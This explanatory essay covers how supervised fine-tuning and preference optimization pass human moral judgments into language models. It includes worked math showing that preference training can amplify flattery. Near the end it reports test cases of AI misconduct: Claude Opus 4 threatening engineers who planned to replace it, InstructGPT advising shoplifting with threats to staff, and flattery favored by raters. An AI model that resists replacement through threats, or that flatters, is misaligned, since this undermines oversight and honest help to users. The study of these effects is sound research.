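# Demonstrations and preference comparisons as sources of moral behavior in language models

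## How people's writing and people's choices enter a language model

A language model produces text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Its moral habits, such as whether it flatters, refuses, lectures or tells an unwelcome truth, come largely from people through two channels. Through the imitation channel, the model learns to predict text that others wrote, from web pages to example answers that a company commissioned. Through the comparison channel, it learns from people's judgments that one answer is better than another. Both channels carry a moral signal, meaning information about what is right, decent or acceptable to do or say, but the two signals can differ. For example, someone who would write a friend a white lie may still pick the candid letter when comparing it with one that contains the lie.

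One prompt is enough to show how people's writing and choices enter a model during training. Suppose a user types: "My friend gave me the manuscript of her first novel. I found it dull, and she wants my opinion. What should I tell her?"

### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining. The model works through a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet, and at each point predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. The result is a base model, which treats the question about the novel as the opening of a document. It might continue with a kind reply, a sneer, or more letters to the same advice column. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang,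 Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports an example from GPT-3, then OpenAI's large base model. Asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced a list of further questions, including how to get away with murder and how to win back an ex-girlfriend.

The moral signal in pretraining comes from text in which people argue, advise, confess or insult. There is an enormous amount of this text, and the training procedure does not distinguish advice the author would defend from advice the author wrote to hurt someone.

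In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates only answers that people wrote for this training. Paid workers, called labelers or annotators, receive or make up a prompt and write the answer they think an assistant should give, which is called a demonstration. For the novel, a labeler might write, "Tell her which parts held your attention, then say that the middle dragged for you, and ask if she wants the details." The model learns to predict the words of the answer from the prompt, using the same calculation as in pretraining.

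A model trained on demonstrations learns moral behavior from what people write when they are paid to advise well, and it learns their manner as well as the content. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the open models of that name, includes a demonstration in which the annotator invented a user who wants a brutal, foul-mouthed roast and then wrote a refusal. The annotator wrote that hurting someone's feelings on purpose is "never acceptable" and proposed constructive feedback instead. A model that learns to reproduce this answer learns the refusal, the sweeping moral claim and the slightly prim tone together.

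After SFT, the model can answer the question about the novel in many ways because it draws each token with some randomness. Developers use that variety to collect preference comparisons, in which the model produces two or more answers to one prompt and a person chooses the best. One answer might read, "Tell her you loved it. Finishing a novel is a huge achievement." Another might recommend gentle candor. The record holds the prompt, the answers and the choice, but seldom the reason. Without the reason, the record is the same whether the labeler chose candor on principle or because that answer was better written. The moral signal at this stage comes from people's choices among answers the model wrote.

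No team of labelers could read every answer that the next stage produces, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to judge answers in their place. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. It learns to score the chosen answer in each recorded pair above the rejected one, and can then score answers that no person has seen. The score combines candor, kindness, length and grammar. Because helpfulness and safety sometimes conflict, Meta trained a separate reward model for each.

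The last stage is preference optimization. The model writes an answer about the novel, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. A KL penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting version as its scores rise. The whole sequence of comparisons, reward model and reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its classic algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). A later alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on the recorded pairs without a separate reward model. Another, GRPO, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards.

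*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SFT followed by reinforcement learning remains the common order, but also describes a fast-growing body of work that blends the two. In practice, developers repeat the later stages. Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions, because a reward model trained only on answers from earlier versions becomes unreliable at scoring answers from newer ones.

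OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that training on demonstrations and comparisons used less than 2 percent as much compute and data as pretraining, and suggests that it mainly "unlocks" abilities the base model already had. If so, the labeler who picks the candid answer about the novel makes the model more likely to give a kind of answer it could already write, rather than teaching it what candor is.

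### Why developers added judging to writing

SFT alone turns a base model into one that answers questions, but its reliance on imitation is a reason to train the model further. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's account of a 2020 project, argues that developers usually want good answers rather than imitations of people. A model that predicts what a person would say may invent facts where a person would have guessed, or repeat a prejudice a person would have voiced.

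Comparisons offer a way around this, since judging an answer is often easier than writing one. Few people could write the ideal paragraph about a friend's dull novel on the spot, but many more would recognize it. People can therefore prefer answers better than any they could have written, so a model trained on their judgments isn't strictly limited to their own writing skill.

The 2020 project tested the idea on a narrow task, summarizing Reddit posts. OpenAI trained some models to imitate the short summaries that posters had written themselves. It then hired about 80 contractors to compare pairs of summaries, fitted a reward model to their choices, and used PPO to train models to score highly on it. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way beat a 12-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate, and the contractors preferred the smaller model's summaries to the posters' own.

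That result supports the argument only in part. The posters were not professional writers, and OpenAI conceded that better reference summaries were possible and that it had not spent a similar budget on high-quality demonstrations to see how well imitation could work. The experiment shows that training on people's choices can make a model write better than mediocre human writers, but it leaves open whether the model would also beat the best writing the same money could buy.

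The project also gave early evidence of how closely a model picks up its judges' tastes. The contractors tended to like longer summaries, and the models drifted to the maximum length allowed. Correcting for length lowered the rate at which people preferred the larger 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human ones from 70 to 65 percent. In an earlier project, labelers had given high marks to summaries that the researchers thought average, and the models had turned out average too. OpenAI also noted that the method can train a model toward a standard of good behavior but cannot determine what the standard should be, a limit that matters more for morals than for summaries. Where people disagree about the standard, the company thought that the researchers' own labels were probably the wrong benchmark and that people whom the technology would affect should help set it.

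### InstructGPT

Two years later, OpenAI applied the method to almost anything a customer might ask. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 using demonstrations, comparisons and PPO, and named the result InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the hiring platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI to write the demonstrations and make the comparisons.

The researchers screened for people who would notice offensive or harmful answers. Candidates flagged sensitive passages in a set of texts and ranked several model answers by quality, and the researchers checked how often these judgments matched their own. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. Finally, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The soft cutoffs were 75 percent agreement on the flags and rankings and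 a grade of 6 on the written answers.

A test like that selects people whose reactions resemble the researchers'. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their model had taken on the preferences of a particular set of labelers, who followed the researchers' instructions and worked on prompts from OpenAI's customers. They did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. Even after the screening, labelers agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time.

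The demonstration set covered about 13,000 training prompts, most of them written by labelers. The comparison set covered about 33,000, most of them from customers. For each comparison prompt, a labeler ranked between four and nine answers, which gives 6 to 36 pairs, so the reward model was trained on roughly ten times as many pairs as prompts. The PPO stage used another 31,000 customer prompts, without labels.

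Very few of these prompts explicitly raised an ethical question. Among the training prompts that labelers categorized, requests for moral judgment made up 0.3 percent of those used for demonstrations and 1.1 percent of those used for comparisons. About 46 percent of customers' prompts, the largest share, asked for open-ended writing, while question answering and brainstorming were considerably less common. The labelers taught GPT-3 about conduct mostly through how they handled ordinary requests.

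Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the largest SFT model about 73 percent of the time, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The results for truthfulness and toxicity were less clear-cut. The team measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. To measure toxicity, it had the models continue sentences from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the results with Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector. The figures below are for the 175-billion-parameter models. The last column is InstructGPT itself, for which the team mixed some pretraining text back in during PPO so that the model would not lose other skills.

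| Automatic measure | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers | 28.4% | 51.5% | 75.5% | 71.2% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| Toxicity, no instruction | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity, instruction to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity, instruction to be biased and offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |

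The SFT model nearly doubled GPT-3's truthfulness score, but almost all of the gain came from true but uninformative answers. The RLHF models appear to have learned to give answers that were both true and useful, though they improved less than the table suggests. In their acknowledgments, Ouyang and colleagues thanked two of the benchmark's creators for pointing out that the automatic scoring exaggerated the PPO models' gains. When people scored the answers, the improvement over GPT-3 was small, though statistically significant.

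In the toxicity results, training on comparisons did not by itself make the models less toxic. Without an instruction, the RLHF models were about as toxic as GPT-3. They improved when instructed to be respectful and became far more toxic than either GPT-3 or the SFT model when instructed to be offensive, because they had learned to do as the user asks. Human raters judged the SFT model the least toxic but liked its continuations least, and the team suspected that it was writing very short or degenerate text.

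The instructions to the labelers explain a good part of this. OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data, but reversed the order for the final evaluation. InstructGPT answered the grocery-store question with shoplifting tips, including a suggestion to bribe or threaten an employee, whereas GPT-3 had responded with other questions. The researchers traced InstructGPT's answer to the priority on helpfulness. A milder problem was that InstructGPT often hedged on plain questions, such as what happens to a pumpkin when someone fires a cannonball at it. The researchers suspected but did not test that this happened because labelers were instructed to reward epistemic humility.

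InstructGPT is an uneven test of demonstrations against preference comparisons. The RLHF models had everything the SFT model had, plus several times as much human feedback, on prompts closer to those of the test. Their advantage shows that comparisons add something to demonstrations, but not that a model learns more from a comparison than from a demonstration for the same effort.

### Meta's turn from written answers to comparisons

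When Meta built the chat version of Llama 2, many on the team initially preferred demonstrations, because a model can learn from every word of a written answer, while a comparison provides only one choice between two whole answers. The team left out millions of examples from outside datasets and commissioned better ones. They stopped at 27,540 after checking 180 examples and finding that the model trained on such demonstrations often answered as well as the annotators. Meta then spent more of its annotation money on comparisons, eventually gathering about 1.4 million.

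*Llama 2* gives two main reasons why this worked. The first is that annotators vary greatly as writers, and a model that imitates them learns their careless answers along with their good ones and can write no better than the best of them. When the same people compare answers, they are "arguably" more consistent, and the reward model soon learns to give careless answers low scores. The second reason, which OpenAI's project had already suggested, is that a model may write something no annotator would have thought of, and annotators can still tell that it is good, much as people who cannot paint can criticize a painting. Meta's team also found the method cheap and quick for what it achieved.

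The claim about consistency holds best where the choice is easy. Meta's annotators marked how strongly they preferred the answer they chose. On safety comparisons, the safety reward model predicted their choice 94 percent of the time when they had called one answer significantly better, but only 55 percent of the time, close to chance, when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. The annotators also agreed with one another more on the clear cases. In the example of the friend's novel, this would mean that comparisons reliably teach a model not to advise cruelty. But when two decent answers balance candor and kindness differently, the recorded choice may reflect little more than one annotator's taste at the time.

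In its safety data, Meta put its own definition of safety ahead of annotators' choices. It left out every pair in which an annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, reasoning that people would find the safer answer better anyway.

Since then, models have taken over much of the writing and judging. Jiang and colleagues find that researchers increasingly use openly released models to generate their training data.

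## What each training objective takes from the same people

Neither OpenAI nor Meta tested demonstrations against preference comparisons under equal conditions. A calculation can make that comparison by keeping the people the same and changing only the training objective, the quantity that training minimizes or maximizes.

In an invented example, many users ask a version of this question: "I skipped my friend's farewell party because I was tired, and now she won't answer my messages. Did I wrong her?" Of the people who write answers, 60 percent say candidly that the user let the friend down and should apologize, 30 percent flatter the user by saying they had every right to rest, and 10 percent cruelly call the user a worthless friend. When people from the same group compare answers, they choose the flattering answer over the candid one 55 percent of the time and the cruel answer over the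 candid one 10 percent of the time. These people mostly write candid answers, but when comparing answers they slightly prefer flattery to candor and strongly prefer candor to cruelty.

### Imitation copies the proportions

For a single demonstration, the imitation loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the written answer:

imitation loss = −log p(answer | prompt)

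The vertical bar means "given". The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the loss is a sum with one term per token. The loss is 0 when the model gives an answer a probability of 1, and about 4.6 (using natural logarithms) when the probability is 1 in 100. Training lowers the average loss over the demonstrations.

In the example, a model that answers candidly 60 percent of the time, flatters 30 percent and is cruel 10 percent has an average loss of 0.90. A better-behaved model, candid 98 percent of the time and flattering or cruel 1 percent each, has an average loss of 1.85, because it assigns so little probability to flattering and cruel answers that each such demonstration adds a large loss. Any departure from the writers' proportions raises the average, so with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit them, the optimum is to be candid,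 flattering and cruel exactly as often as the writers are.

In general, the average loss equals the KL divergence between the writers' distribution and the model's, plus a constant that depends only on how varied the writers are. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), which introduced DPO, gives a simple example of the problem. Developers may want a model to know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but not to assert it in half of its answers. The imitation loss rewards both together. To get a different optimum, a developer has to change the demonstrations. Deleting the cruel answers, for instance, would move the optimum to 67 percent candid and 33 percent flattering.

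### From choices to rewards

A record of choices has no proportions of answers to copy, so developers need an assumption about how choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden reward r and makes the chance that answer A beats answer B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

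The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50 percent, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent and a difference of 3 gives 95 percent.

The formula also converts percentages into rewards, because the difference between two answers' rewards is the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. If the candid answer has a reward of 0, odds of 55 to 45 give the flattering answer a reward of 0.20, and odds of 10 to 90 give the cruel answer a reward of −2.20.

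A reward model learns to score answers from recorded comparisons between pairs of them. Its loss on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the rater's choosing the answer they chose. This has the same form as the imitation loss, except that the model predicts a rater's choice instead of a writer's words.

The Bradley-Terry model also predicts the results of comparisons that no rater made. The flattering answer scores 2.40 higher than the cruel one, so raters should prefer it 92 percent of the time. If real raters chose differently, a single score per answer could not describe their preferences.

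### What optimization does to the proportions

Preference optimization maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The best possible trade-off has an exact formula, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work:

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the formula as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. PPO approaches this optimum by trial and error. DPO solves the formula for the reward, then replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss with the model's own probabilities relative to the starting model's.

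If training starts from the imitation model with β set to 1, the candid answer keeps its weight of 0.6. The flattering answer goes from 0.3 to 0.3 × 1.22, or 0.367, and the cruel one from 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.11, or 0.011. Dividing each weight by the total of 0.978 gives about 61 percent candid, 38 percent flattering and 1 percent cruel. With β at 0.1, the exponent is ten times as large, so the flattering answer's weight is multiplied by 7.4 and the cruel one's is divided by about 3.5 billion.

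| Training | Candid | Flattering | Cruel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Optimization, β = 1 | 61% | 38% | 1% |
| Optimization, β = 0.5 | 57% | 43% | 0.1% |
| Optimization, β = 0.1 | 21% | 79% | almost 0% |

Training on preference comparisons nearly eliminates cruelty, which raters condemn, even under mild optimization. It also amplifies flattery, a failing the raters share. Flattery becomes more common than candor once β falls below about 0.29, even though the writers were candid twice as often as they flattered and the raters were almost evenly split between the two.

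Dividing the reward by β raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, odds of 55 to 45 become 7.4 to 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard RLHF and DPO can amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude in this way. It traces the effect to the KL penalty, which uses a single weight, β, to keep the model's answers both varied and likely under the starting model. The paper's alternative, Soft Preference Learning, weights the two separately, so a developer can encourage more variety without tying the model more closely to its starting point.

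A β of 1 does not in general reproduce the raters' split either. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that, with two possible answers, it does so only if the starting model gives both the same probability. In that case, the flattering and candid answers would end at 55 and 45 percent. In the example, the starting model favors the candid answer two to one, so the flattering answer ends at 38 percent. An answer that the starting model never gives stays at zero however much raters would like it, a result the paper calls preference collapse. The writers therefore still influence the model's answers after optimization.

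### How closely real training follows the formulas

Both formulas describe an ideal endpoint. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens in practice by controlling the mix of opinions in the training data. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers, and reworded each question 25 times. They then built eleven training sets in which the share of examples giving one group's answer ranged from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. They trained three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with SFT alone, or with SFT followed by DPO, GRPO or both.

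On questions that the training data covered, every path, including SFT, amplified the imbalance. A model whose training examples mostly took the Democratic side took that side even more often than the examples did. The effect remained in the model's full distribution of answers and on the training examples themselves, so forcing the model to pick one option and new wording don't fully explain it. Paths that ended in GRPO amplified the imbalance least. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed close to the training mixture. Imitation keeps the proportions of its training data at the ideal optimum, but real fine-tuning can overshoot them.

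Another experiment by Liu and colleagues matches the formulas better. The imitation optimum depends only on the demonstrations, whereas preference optimization rescales the starting model's probabilities according to reward. Balanced demonstrations should therefore erase an existing leaning, while balanced comparisons, which imply a reward difference of zero, should leave it unchanged. Liu and colleagues prepared eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic in their answers. A second round of SFT could bring each version to an even split when the final data were between 40 and 60 percent Democratic. DPO on balanced data left them close to where they began, and moving the most partisan versions to the middle took a clear majority of opposing examples.

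Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, offer a reason why SFT moves a model so freely. They show mathematically that SFT can be treated as a special case of learning a hidden reward, much as DPO does, but that the KL term, which would otherwise hold the model near its starting point, becomes a constant in the SFT objective and so doesn't affect the updates. They compensated by taking smaller training steps during SFT, which in one case raised the model's win rate on an instruction-following test, measured after a later DPO stage, from 15.6 to 21.5 percent.

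Their DPO runs used a β of 0.01, at which the formula would turn odds of 55 to 45 into roughly 500 million to 1. Training for a limited number of small steps may stop far short of that, which is one reason to use the worked example as a guide to the direction of the change and not to its size.

### Imitators that outperform the people they copy

Meta argued that an imitator can write no better than the best of the people it copies. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove that this is true in one setting and false in another. If several experts contribute equally to the training data and every answer has a quality score, a model that reproduces their pooled answers earns the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the best expert's score.

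The conclusion changes if the developer lowers the model's temperature setting. At a temperature of 1, the model gives each answer with the probability it learned. Near 0, it almost always gives the most likely answer. Low temperature therefore works like a majority vote among the experts, and the model will outperform the best expert if the majority vote would.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained small models to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess, excluding players above a certain rating. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. The likely explanation is that weak players blunder in different ways, so their blunders cancel out, while adding stronger players made the moves in the data less varied.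 Most of the gain came from a few positions where the model avoided a serious mistake. The team describes this as noise removal and says it is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

In the missed-party example, a temperature near zero makes the imitation model candid every time, if each answer counts as a single choice. (Real models apply the temperature token by token, which complicates this.) Flattery and cruelty both disappear without any input from raters, but only because most writers were candid. If 60 percent had flattered, the model would flatter every user. Imitation at low temperature therefore magnifies what people commonly write, while optimization magnifies what they commonly choose.

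Any such vote can fail when the voters make the same errors. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on facts about a fictional world as told by simulated experts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20 percent of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80 percent of queries correctly at temperature zero, but did little better than a single expert at temperature 1. The researchers note, however, that people who know little about a subject tend to share misconceptions, which the vote can then confirm.

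Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways a model can outperform the people it imitates. If people write more about what they know well, the model can learn each subject mainly from those who understand it. And if facts from different experts fit together, the model can combine them to answer a question that none of the experts could. Either might happen with moral advice. People who have cared for a dying parent may write more, and more wisely, about it than people who haven't. However, the experiments covered only invented facts, and there is no list of correct answers for moral advice that would show when the model had outperformed its sources.

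### What demonstrations and comparisons leave open

A demonstration doesn't show why the writer gave that answer. A writer might tell the user to apologize out of respect for honesty, out of sympathy for the friend, or to follow the company's guidelines on candor. The imitation loss is the same in all these cases, even though the motives would lead to different answers in other situations. The pooled data also doesn't show whether 60 percent of writers are always candid or every writer is candid 60 percent of the time.

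*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyzes such gaps mathematically. It covers algorithms that infer a person's reward function, meaning the scores that would explain the person's behavior, and examines which reward functions remain possible even with unlimited data. SFT itself doesn't try to recover a reward function, so the results bear on what demonstrations could reveal in principle. If a demonstrator always acts optimally, their behavior fits every reward function with the same best actions. Seeing such a person give candid advice shows that they rank candor first, but not how much they prefer it to flattery.

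Comparisons can reveal those distances because raters are inconsistent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 55 percent figure means that flattery beats candor narrowly, and the 10 percent figure means that cruelty loses by a lot. If raters were perfectly consistent, their choices would reveal only the order, with flattering first, candid second and cruel last, since a reward gap of 0.2 and a gap of 20 would produce identical records. Skalse and colleagues warn that the extra information depends heavily on people's errors following the assumed pattern, in which mistakes are more likely when two options are close in value. They add that real people are unlikely to follow this pattern exactly.

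A 55 percent preference for flattery over truth could mean that every rater is nearly indifferent, or that 55 percent firmly want flattery and 45 percent firmly want the truth. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model in which each answer's reward has an average and a spread, and proves that pairwise choices alone cannot determine both. Adding two kinds of label on individual answers, which the paper calls anchors, is enough to determine them.

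Even when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, comparisons determine only differences in reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that adding the same amount to every reward leaves the likelihood of the choices unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues show that the amount can vary from prompt to prompt without changing either the likelihood or the optimized policy. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) draws the same conclusion for comparisons between whole sequences of events.

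The scale has no zero, which matters for morals because a comparison can only mark an answer as better or worse than another, not as acceptable or unacceptable. If both answers about the party had been cruel, the milder insult would have won, and the record would look the same as if a good answer had beaten a fair one. A developer who wants to separate acceptable answers from unacceptable ones has to collect another kind of label, as Meta did when its annotators marked answers as safe or unsafe.

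Comparisons also provide little information about answers that raters never saw. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives a small example with three possible answers, of which raters saw two and preferred the first. SFT on the preferred answer has one optimum, which gives that answer every time, while DPO has many. One DPO optimum gives the preferred answer 20 percent of the time, the rejected answer never, and the third answer 80 percent of the time. It fits the comparison perfectly because the preferred answer is still infinitely more likely than the rejected one, but no one approved the answer the model usually gives. In the party example, the third answer might be a sermon on friendship that neither the writers nor the raters had in mind.

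Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data, such as demonstrations and preference comparisons, reduces ambiguity about the reward when each rules out possibilities that the other allows. They add that most sources from the same environment leave similar ambiguities, and that evidence from several environments may help more. They also show that a reward function learned in one environment can be almost unconstrained in another where actions have different consequences. This result depends on how they define rewards, but it is a reason for caution about applying a reward learned from conversations about missed parties to a model that acts in the world.

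### The first direct test

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to compare the two objectives directly on moral questions. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, using pairs of one good text and one bad text. The imitation models trained only on the good texts, learning to predict them. The preference models learned to score the good text in each pair higher than the bad one, using the Bradley-Terry loss.

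The test measured whether a model could pick out the better text in new examples. A preference model passed if it gave the better text a higher score, and an imitation model passed if it assigned the better text a higher probability, averaged over tokens so that length would not determine the result.

Five of the test datasets came from ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues built it to measure how well models predict common moral judgments, and described it in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). Paid workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of the scenarios, and some longer ones came from Reddit. Other workers relabeled the scenarios, and the researchers threw out any on which people disagreed.

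| ETHICS dataset | What the model has to judge | Kind of label | Result in Askell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Whether the narrator did something clearly wrong | Yes or no | About equal |
| Deontology | Whether an excuse or a supposed duty is reasonable | Yes or no | About equal |
| Justice | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim to deserve something, is reasonable | Yes or no | About equal |
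| Virtue ethics | Whether a character shows a given trait | Yes or no | About equal |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two scenarios is more pleasant for the person in it | Ranking | Preference modeling clearly better |

The same division appeared outside ethics. Preference modeling did clearly better on two other ranked tasks, choosing the better summary and choosing the most sensible continuation of a story. It brought little or no benefit on two tasks with right and wrong answers, one involving computer code and the other the missing last word of a passage. On the ranked tasks, its advantage tended to grow with model size.

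Askell and colleagues explain the pattern by the information that imitation has to leave out. When quality comes in degrees, a model trained by imitation must either learn from only the best examples, which are few, or copy many mediocre ones. Imitation leaves out little when the label is yes-or-no, because a model that learns to write "wrong" after a story about theft has in effect also learned not to write "acceptable". Showing it the rejected label as well adds almost nothing.

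The Utilitarianism result may be less informative about morals than it first appears. One of its pairs compares eating an apple that turns out to be sour with eating a laundry detergent pod. A preference model trained on such pairs learns to score pleasantness, while an imitation model learns to write about pleasant events and is then tested on whether it assigns the pleasant text a higher probability. But the probability of a text also depends on how common its words and events are, so it is a poor measure of pleasantness. The imitation model might have done better if the researchers had shown it both scenarios and trained it to name the more pleasant one.

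The contrast between ranked and yes-or-no moral questions also relies on a single ranked dataset, which covers how pleasant events are rather than how people ought to act. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the disputed cases, so none of the five datasets tests what happens when raters split 55 to 45, where we would expect problems based on the worked example.

Most importantly, the experiment measured whether models recognize better answers, not whether they give them. Askell and colleagues argued that a model that struggles to recognize good outcomes will also struggle to learn how to produce them, and that this must be true when a preference model supplies the reward in reinforcement learning. Their argument shows that recognition is necessary but not that it is enough, because a reward model can predict raters' choices perfectly and still steer the party answer toward flattery.

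In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) later used ETHICS to measure how much moral recognition a model has before it is trained on human judgments. They tested four open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Without using human labels, they ran an algorithm that searches for a set of true-or-false labels that don't contradict each other and that the base model can best predict from one another. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on commonsense morality from 65 to 86 percent. Models fine-tuned on these labels matched models fine-tuned on human labels on most of the ETHICS tasks.

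Utilitarianism was again the exception. Alizadeh and colleagues had turned its rankings into true-or-false claims, yet Llama 3.1 8B rose only from 52 to 60 percent, and the 70-billion-parameter version from 76 to 82. They attribute this to the difficulty of weighing consequences. Some pairs also contain two scenarios that are nearly equal. In one such pair, a boy giggles through a game of hide-and-seek in one scenario, and in the other the game tires him out enough to nap without whining.

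The study also found that ready-made chat models beat their base versions when both answered without examples. We can't tell from this comparison which objective was responsible, because the chat models had already gone through all of their later training. But the self-labeling results suggest that much of the ability to recognize right and wrong in clear cases came from pretraining.

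## Moral habits absorbed from human-written text in pretraining

The base models that Alizadeh and colleagues tested could already tell right from wrong in clear cases. They had learned this from text, almost none of which was written to teach machines morality. Pretraining minimizes the same imitation loss as SFT, but over far more text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained their models on 550 billion tokens, mostly from the web, and then on only about 4 billion tokens of example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. The later stages have to build on or counteract whatever moral habits pretraining leaves behind.

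### Norms, falsehoods and hostile speech

Predicting what people write requires some grasp of what they want and what they think of one another. *The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), gives an example from a base model's fiction. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and David writes a lukewarm reference. A model that produces this story has learned from the same sentences both that friends owe each other help and how to betray a friend without lying.

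Some pretraining text is harmful. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic safety classifier over about 500 million documents from a public pretraining collection. Documents rated 3 or higher, on a scale from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), made up 5.5 percent of the tokens.

Early tests showed how such text affects a base model's output. GPT-3 scored poorly on TruthfulQA, which called the typical errors "imitative falsehoods" because the model was repeating misconceptions that many people had written down. RealToxicityPrompts tested whether models also reproduce hostile speech. These scores are now of historical interest, since current assistants have gone through much more training after pretraining than GPT-3 had. The current question is whether that later training removes what the model absorbed or only keeps it from appearing in the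 output.

Minder and colleagues have evidence that supervised fine-tuning mostly hides a model's tendency to give harmful answers. After fine-tuning that included safety examples, their 3-billion-parameter models complied with about 2 percent of the harmful requests in one set. Further training on 60,000 harmless samples of chemistry teaching material raised the rate to between 20 and 60 percent, depending on the model. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry material brought the rate back to about 2 percent.

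In the same study, deleting harmful documents before pretraining did little to change the model's values. In moral dilemmas, a model pretrained without those documents put learning and creativity first, as the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues also cite work in which including some toxic text in pretraining led to safer models in the end, apparently because a model that can represent bad behavior is easier to train away from it.

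### What models learn about AI from stories about AI

People wrote about thinking machines long before they could build them, and in many of their stories the machines turn on their makers. Marks and colleagues argue that this matters because pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional AIs. In their account, later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and the model fills in whatever that training leaves open from characters it learned in pretraining.

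They illustrate this with Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model. They started its private reasoning with words about being careful not to reveal a secret goal, and the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training rewarded such a goal. Because the researchers introduced the idea of a secret goal, the example shows where the model's picture of a sinister AI comes from, not that the model has a hidden aim. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter account of the theory, calls such associations "baggage" and names HAL 9000 and the Terminator.

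Anthropic has made a stronger claim about its agentic misalignment tests, which are fictional scenarios that check whether a model acting on its own will blackmail, sabotage or leak to reach a goal or avoid replacement. In these tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened the engineers who planned to replace it. Anthropic believes the original source of this behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how later Claude models stopped blackmailing in the tests after the company changed its training, in part by adding synthetic documents about the assistant's character. This result doesn't show that internet text caused the blackmail. Testing that would require changing the text about AI in the pretraining data while keeping everything else the same.

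### Experiments that change the text about AI

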